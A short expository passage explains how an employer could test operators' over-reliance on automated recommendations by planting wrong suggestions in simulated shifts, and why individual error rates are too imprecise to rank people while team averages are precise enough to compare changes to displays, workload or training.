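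An employer could test for over-reliance on a small scale by planting wrong recommendations in simulated shifts. With 20 planted errors, an operator's measured rate of over-reliance would typically be off by about 11 percentage points if her true rate were 50%, which is too imprecise to rank individuals. If 30 operators each faced 20 errors, the team's average would typically be off by only about 2 points. The employer could then change the display, workload or training and see whether the team caught more of the planted errors.
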